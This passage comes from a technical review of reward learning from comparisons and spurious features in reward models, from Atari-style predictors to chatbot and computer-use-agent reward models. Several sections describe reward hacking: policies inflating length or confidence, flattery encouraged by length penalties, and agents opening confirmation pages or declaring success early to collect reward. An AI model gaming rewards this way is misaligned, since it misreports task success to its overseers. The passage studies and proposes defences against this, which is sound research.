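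The recordings came from an almost random policy, an expert policy and one in between. Runs with low returns made up at most 10% of the data, to imitate settings where failures have serious consequences. The limit makes the problem harder, because failed runs probably include examples of calm water away from the goal.

Their method, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), keeps a ranked list of runs and adds to it in four steps:

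1. It uses a Bayesian neural network, which stores a probability distribution over its weights, and draws ten sets of weights from it.
2. It selects the run whose place in the ranking would reveal most about which weights are right.
3. It finds that place by asking for comparisons with runs already in the list. Runs that the judge considers equal share a place.
4. It derives further comparisons from the ranking. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C.

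For the second step, let Pᵢ(k) be the probability that the network with weight set i assigns to place k, and let P̄(k) be the average over all the sets. The expected information is approximately

average over i of Σₖ Pᵢ(k) · log(Pᵢ(k) / P̄(k)).

Suppose there are only two sets of weights. If each gives a different place a 100% chance, the result is log 2, or 0.69. If both give the same two places a 50% chance each, the result is zero. The formula therefore favours runs on which the sampled networks make different predictions over runs on which they all make the same uncertain prediction.

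A full ranking of 30 runs contains 435 pairs, but at most 119 of them need to be compared directly, and the rest can be derived. This assumes that the answers are error-free and that each new run is first compared with the middle of the list, with every answer halving the remaining range. IMPEC can reduce the number of questions further by using the network's predicted reward to guess where a run belongs.

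Every method received the same number of answers, 300 for four of the tasks and 600 for Lava-Position and Go to Door. IMPEC used some of its answers on random pairs and the rest on ranking. The table shows the average true return over five runs. The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing IMPEC lead ordinary preference learning by this much if the two were equally good.

| Task | Ordinary preference learning | Most informative single pairs | IMPEC | p-value for IMPEC |
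|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 7.33 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 | 3.60 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 | 9.93 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

The gains are large in four tasks, but the evidence is strong only for Lava-Position. Chen and colleagues report that the averages depend mainly on how often a predictor learns the wrong goal altogether. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary preference learning failed six times. Choosing the most informative single pairs, without a ranking, also failed six times, so active selection alone did not help. IMPEC failed four times when it picked runs at random and three times without the derived comparisons.

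Ordinary preference learning needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC. That is five times as many human answers as IMPEC used, since IMPEC started from 150 pairs and used another 150 answers for ranking. The paper describes the difference as ten times the data because it counts only the initial 150 pairs.

The ranking also makes wrong answers more harmful. If placing a run takes five answers and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 41% chance of at least one error. An early error can put the run far from its correct place and produce many false derived comparisons. Chen and colleagues kept the noise low in their experiments and name sensitivity to noise as a limitation. IMPEC also cannot record new behaviour. If no recording shows calm water away from the goal, no choice of questions can reveal the predictor's error.

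### Asking for a reason

Explaining a choice provides information that the choice alone does not. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* introduces ReCouPLe, a method that turns a short reason such as "the cube is larger" into a training signal.

A language model whose weights stay fixed converts the reason into a list of numbers, the vector ψ, and the task description into another vector, θ. A trainable network, the encoder, converts each clip into a vector φ of the same length. The clip's reward is the dot product φ·θ, the sum of the products of matching entries. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points along the reason's vector and a remainder:

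φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²)·ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits accordingly into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to r∥ alone, so the part connected with the reason has to explain the choice. In the stricter of two versions, a second loss penalises any difference in the remainder between clips A and B:

consistency loss = (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))².

In an invented example, ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 1). The preferred clip, with a large red cube, has φ = (3, 4), and the other, with a small blue cube, has φ = (1, 0). Their total rewards are 7 and 1, so the standard loss is nearly zero and training on it would change little. With ReCouPLe, r∥ is 3 for the preferred clip and 1 for the other, which gives a loss of 0.13, and the remainders of 4 and 0 add a consistency loss of 16. Training therefore reduces the difference between the remainders and increases the difference along the reason's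 direction.

A third loss limits r∥ to a set share of the reward's total size, so the remainder does not disappear. The more lenient version allows the remainders to differ but encourages a larger difference in r∥. It suits comparisons in which the clips differ in several relevant ways.

If the larger cube is always red, the encoder could represent redness instead of size along the direction for the reason "larger" and still satisfy every loss. Training on several tasks makes this harder, because the larger cube's colour differed between tasks while the reason stayed the same. A standard predictor can still use the task description to pick the right colour for each task. The description can't be used this way in r∥, where it only multiplies the score by a fixed number, but the encoder could still recognise the task from the scene. The paper reports no results for ReCouPLe trained on a single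 task, so it is unclear how much reasons help without this variety.

The table shows accuracy after the colour swap for predictors trained on images from all four tasks, with 500 comparisons per task. The middle column shows a simpler method, which adds a second comparison loss on the stated reason but does not split the reward.

| Task | No reasons | Reasons as an extra loss | ReCouPLe, strict version |
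|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 53.3% | 80.7% | 96.0% |
| Push | 86.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Place | 83.3% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Pull | 58.7% | 83.3% | 98.0% |

Much of the improvement comes from simply using the reasons. With only two training tasks, picking up and pushing, the extra loss raised accuracy on picking up from 16.7% to just 29.0%, while ReCouPLe reached 70.7%. When the predictors received a list of each cube's properties instead of images, average accuracy over four tasks rose only from 86.4% to 87.8%, and accuracy on the pulling task fell.

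ReCouPLe also performed better when floor colours were swapped. The lenient version scored 79.3% and 90.0% on two pushing tasks, compared with 36.7% and 22.7% for a predictor trained on both tasks without reasons. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often in the colour-swapped scenes than those trained with the other two methods. On a new task without comparisons, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 66.3%, still not far above guessing.

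Most of the benefit of reasons depends on the consistency loss. Without it, average accuracy in a two-task test fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the 71.0% achieved without reasons. Relying on this loss also makes a wrong or incomplete reason risky. If someone prefers a clip because the car overtakes and avoids a crash, but mentions only the overtaking, the strict version trains the predictor to treat the crash as irrelevant.

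All the experiments took place in simulation, and a program, rather than people, wrote every reason. In the cube tasks, the reason was always correct. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases slightly improved the strict version, so the method does not depend on exact wording. But handling paraphrases is much easier than handling people who misjudge why they prefer something.

### What the labels cost

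Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Their contractors typically took four seconds per label, so labeling 100 pairs as ties would take less than seven minutes. Finding clips with equally good driving but different weather takes more work, and someone must first suspect that the weather is a problem. If a simulator can redraw a clip in other weather, a program can label the ties once a person has confirmed that the weather does not matter.

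Active selection does not require anyone to name the irrelevant feature. At the same speed, IMPEC's 300 answers would take 20 minutes and the 1,500 ordinary comparisons 100 minutes, though longer clips would take more time to judge. Each ranking question also depends on the previous answer, so the work is harder to divide among several people.

Nobody measured how long it takes to give a reason, but the results for picking up the larger cube allow a rough estimate of how long it could take and still save time overall. In the two-task test with lists of properties, 200 comparisons per task with reasons led to 73.3% accuracy after the colour swap, while 2,000 without reasons led to 69.3%. At four seconds per comparison, giving reasons saves time as long as each reason takes under 36 seconds. In the placing task, 200 comparisons with reasons did slightly worse than 2,000 without (74.7% against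 76.7%).

People may not need to explain every choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* reports 78.3% accuracy on picking up when a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons per task had reasons, compared with 82.0% when all of them did and 60.0% when none did. The comparisons themselves take 67 minutes per task. If giving a reason takes ten seconds, explaining a quarter of the choices adds about 42 minutes, and explaining all of them adds 2 hours and 47 minutes.

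## Irrelevant features in reward models for language models

Chatbot developers also train on comparisons, but their judges compare two written answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. The reward predictor, usually called a reward model in this field, is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a number. It is trained with the same Bradley-Terry loss as the Atari predictors. The chatbot is the policy, and each answer it writes receives one reward.

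An answer's length, layout and tone can correlate with its quality, much as daylight correlated with good driving in the Enduro examples. A judge may prefer an answer because it is complete, and complete answers tend to be long. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several such features by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold type.

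Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that, in three settings, predicted reward rose during training largely because answers got longer. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the original model. They traced the bias toward length mainly to the reward models, which had learned it from the comparisons.

### Why length differs from the weather

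A bonus for daylight can be harmless in Enduro because the agent can't change the time of day. But a language model chooses every word of its answer, so any weight the reward model puts on length or exclamation marks can change the best policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that policies exaggerate surface features because these are easier to produce than better reasoning. The prompt is the closest counterpart to the time of day, because the policy doesn't choose it. A bonus that depends only on the prompt is the same for every answer and does no harm.

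Length is also sometimes relevant to the quality of an answer, whereas the weather in Enduro never affects the score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example that a good summary should be more concise than a good piece of creative writing. Similarly, if someone asks for three reasons, an answer that gives all three in 60 words is better than one that gives a single reason in 20, but a correction that subtracts points for every word also penalises the two extra reasons.

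### A causal account of comparisons

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a comparison like a medical trial. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, and the person's choice is the outcome. The aim is to predict what people would choose if they saw texts that nobody has shown them. Observed choices are enough for this under three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one this person would make when shown these texts.
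- **Unconfoundedness:** no unobserved factor influences both which texts a person sees and which answer they prefer.
- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Positivity is unrealistic for text, because no dataset could cover more than a tiny share of possible answers. The paper replaces it with two assumptions about features. *Latent sufficiency* means a limited set of features determines the reward. *Latent positivity* means every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. A model can then score a new answer using people's choices between earlier answers with the same features.

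In practice, nobody gives the network a list of the right features, so it has to learn them from the text. *Causal misidentification* occurs when the network relies on something like length instead of the features that drive people's choices. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), a review, describes comparisons in similar terms but treats the prompt as a possible confounder instead of part of the treatment.

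Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers for several qualities, to test the effect of correlated features. A program labelled pairs of answers using a reward weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following. Each training set had 15,000 pairs and a different correlation between the two qualities. The table shows accuracy on new pairs of the same kind and on pairs where one answer was more truthful but the other followed instructions better.

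| Correlation in training | Same kind of pairs | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice. Conflicting pairs were harder even without correlation, so the drop from 64.5% to 57.8% is the fairest measure of the damage. Only conflicting pairs clearly show how much each quality counts. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at a correlation of zero and 14% at 0.9. Both qualities were relevant here, so the experiment shows how a model can weight relevant features wrongly. But a correlation between an answer's length and its overall quality would cause the same shortage of informative pairs.

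Confounding can arise when people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions than other users and may also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to favour jargon in answers to specialised questions, even when the user is not an expert.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset with one set of prompts judged for helpfulness and another judged for harmlessness. An extended version adds artificial labels for the other objective. They varied how often the prompt type matched the judge's objective, and gave the reward model information about the objective in different ways. The simplest model took the objective as an extra input. A second model had a separate output, or *head*, for each objective. A third added an adversary, a small network trained to predict the objective from the model's internal representation.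 *Gradient reversal* flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the shared layers, so those layers learn to remove the information the adversary uses.

| Matching pairs in training | Objective as input | Separate heads | Separate heads and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

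The table shows accuracy on mismatched pairs. The adversary helped only when training included some of these pairs. The method also requires knowing each judge's objective, which developers often don't know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not train any policies on these models. They recommend asking people for their reasons and collecting comparisons between answers that differ in only one feature.

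### Rewriting answers one quality at a time

A simulator can redraw a drive in different weather, but text is harder to edit so cleanly. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that it is very hard to create a counterpart to an answer at half its length. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid this problem by editing the relevant features instead. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

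1. A language model lists the qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. The better version counts as preferred.
3. The method attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on them together with the original comparisons.

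The third step pairs a question about train tickets with two answers about photosynthesis, one long and one short. Both are useless, so a reward model that prefers the long one must be responding to something irrelevant. The tie loss then pulls the two scores together, as it did for equally good driving by day and by night. But a model that multiplies relevance by length would give both answers zero and pass this test despite its bias toward length, just as a pair of idle cars could not expose the faulty Enduro formula.

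The table compares Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open language model. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench uses the same questions with edits that should not change which answer is better, such as extra spaces around punctuation.

| Reward model | Familiar data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
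| Ordinary | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

Crome would have ranked last by accuracy on familiar data. Compared with RRM, its largest gain was in safety, from 73.1% to 84.1%, but its accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 69.2% to 65.8%.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried making ties by paraphrasing an answer or by rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one. These rewrites can accidentally change the content, which makes the tie label wrong, but all the versions with ties did better than a version without them. Matching the content worked best on reWordBench, and using unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench.

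Crome's effect on behaviour was tested with *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 21.9%. On harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time with Crome and 42.1% with the ordinary model. With only two answers per prompt, the rates were 32.2% and 32.8%, so stronger selection made the results less safe with both reward models. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, so it cannot show what a policy would learn from Crome's rewards.

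### Separating length from quality

Another approach is to give length its own part of the reward model. ODIN, a 2024 method, splits the reward output into a quality component and a length component. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains a second model to capture the length bias and penalises the reward model for agreeing with it:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + |correlation(reward, length model's prediction)|.

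Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. The penalty leaves the length visible in the text, unlike a mask that hides an input.

ODIN and this penalty require someone to identify length as the problem in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their model, CausalRM, converts an answer into two lists of numbers, one intended for relevant features and one for irrelevant features. Only the first list reaches the reward output, and a penalty limits how much information that list can carry. An adversary with gradient reversal removes from the second list anything that predicts people's choices. A further loss requires the two lists together to preserve the answer's original representation.

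These losses do not specify which features are irrelevant. If length predicts people's choices, the adversary removes it from the second list, and only the information limit keeps it out of the first.

CausalRM nevertheless did well in a direct test. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, preferred and rejected answers were equally likely to contain the phrase. Compared with training on unaltered data, average accuracy on familiar kinds of prompts fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and by only 1.7 for CausalRM. InfoRM, an earlier method with an information limit but no separate list of irrelevant features, lost 4.0 points, so the limit probably provides much of the protection.

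Yang and colleagues also trained policies with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. GoalRM, another earlier method in the table, trains the representation to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

| Reward model | Accuracy on comparisons | Correct answers by the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
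| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM scored less than two points below the standard model on comparisons, but its policy scored almost 20 points lower. Tien and colleagues found the same mismatch in simulated robots. CausalRM's policy correctly answered 89.6% of problems from other datasets, compared with 83.1% for the standard model's policy and 88.5% for GoalRM's.

In a separate check, CausalRM's average reward hardly changed with the length of the preferred answers. The other reward models gave longer mathematical answers lower scores, so a length penalty could have made their bias worse.

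### What policies do after a correction

A correction can also shift the policy towards a different irrelevant feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the reward

corrected reward = predicted reward − λ · (number of tokens / 100),

where a token is a word or part of a word. At the strongest setting, λ = 8, a qualification of 30 tokens costs 2.4 points, so the policy gains by dropping it unless the reward model values it at more than that.

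| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty changed the model's confidence and factual accuracy, which both stayed at their original levels without it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models favour confident answers. Each setting had four runs, but all the runs used the same small model and the same reward model.

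Length is also linked to other features, such as flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could encourage flattery. However, flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment.

They also retested two published length corrections with best-of-N selection. One fits a curve of reward against length and uses it to adjust the scores. Across a whole set of answers, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of these had a stronger length preference than before. On a set of mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers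 after the correction, and accuracy with one of them fell by 3.6 points.

A correlation across many prompts can be misleading because the policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt. Suppose hard questions get long answers with low scores and easy questions get short answers with high scores. The overall correlation between length and score could then be zero even if the longer answer to each question always scored higher.

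Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or removes something useful, even if the true reward of every answer is known. To prove this, they construct four starting policies with the same reward model, correction and test results, but the trained policies turn out differently. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to confirm a successful correction. They recommend testing corrections on at least two starting policies, with best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

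### Reward models for agents that use computers

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates software by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. Its reward model has to evaluate behaviour in an environment, as reward predictors did on Atari. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), the reward model receives the instruction, the agent's actions and a screenshot for each step. It evaluates single runs instead of comparing pairs, predicting whether the run succeeded and whether each step was correct.

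The screenshots may show a clock, which the agent usually can't influence, and page layouts, which it can change by opening a different page. If a reward model learned to associate confirmation pages with success, the agent could gain reward by opening one without completing the task. A reward model might also learn to give long runs lower scores if failed runs often continue until the step limit. The agent could then gain reward by declaring success too early. *SeekJudge* (2026) notes that runs have grown from tens of steps to hundreds, so such a bias could have a larger effect.

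*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) warns that learned visual rewards can depend on superficial cues, although it bases this warning on work in robotics. *SEAgent* (2025) provides some indirect evidence about layouts. Its reward model was trained only on data from Chrome but reportedly works well on other software, so it probably did not depend entirely on Chrome's appearance.

Benchmarks can be designed to rule out some of these cues. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which tests reward models for agents that use software tools, both runs in a pair have the same environment state and user request. A reward model therefore cannot use background differences to pick the better run, but it could still use differences in run length.

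The paper also describes SeekJudge as the first learned reward to match or beat hand-written success rules in reinforcement learning, measured by the trained policies' success on test tasks. The rules are imperfect, though. When a rule and an AI judge disagreed about a run, human reviewers who knew neither verdict sided with the AI judge more often.

A policy's success rate cannot show whether its reward model responds to the clock or the layout. An experimenter could test this by changing only the clock or the page colours in the screenshots of a recorded run and checking whether the reward model's score changes.
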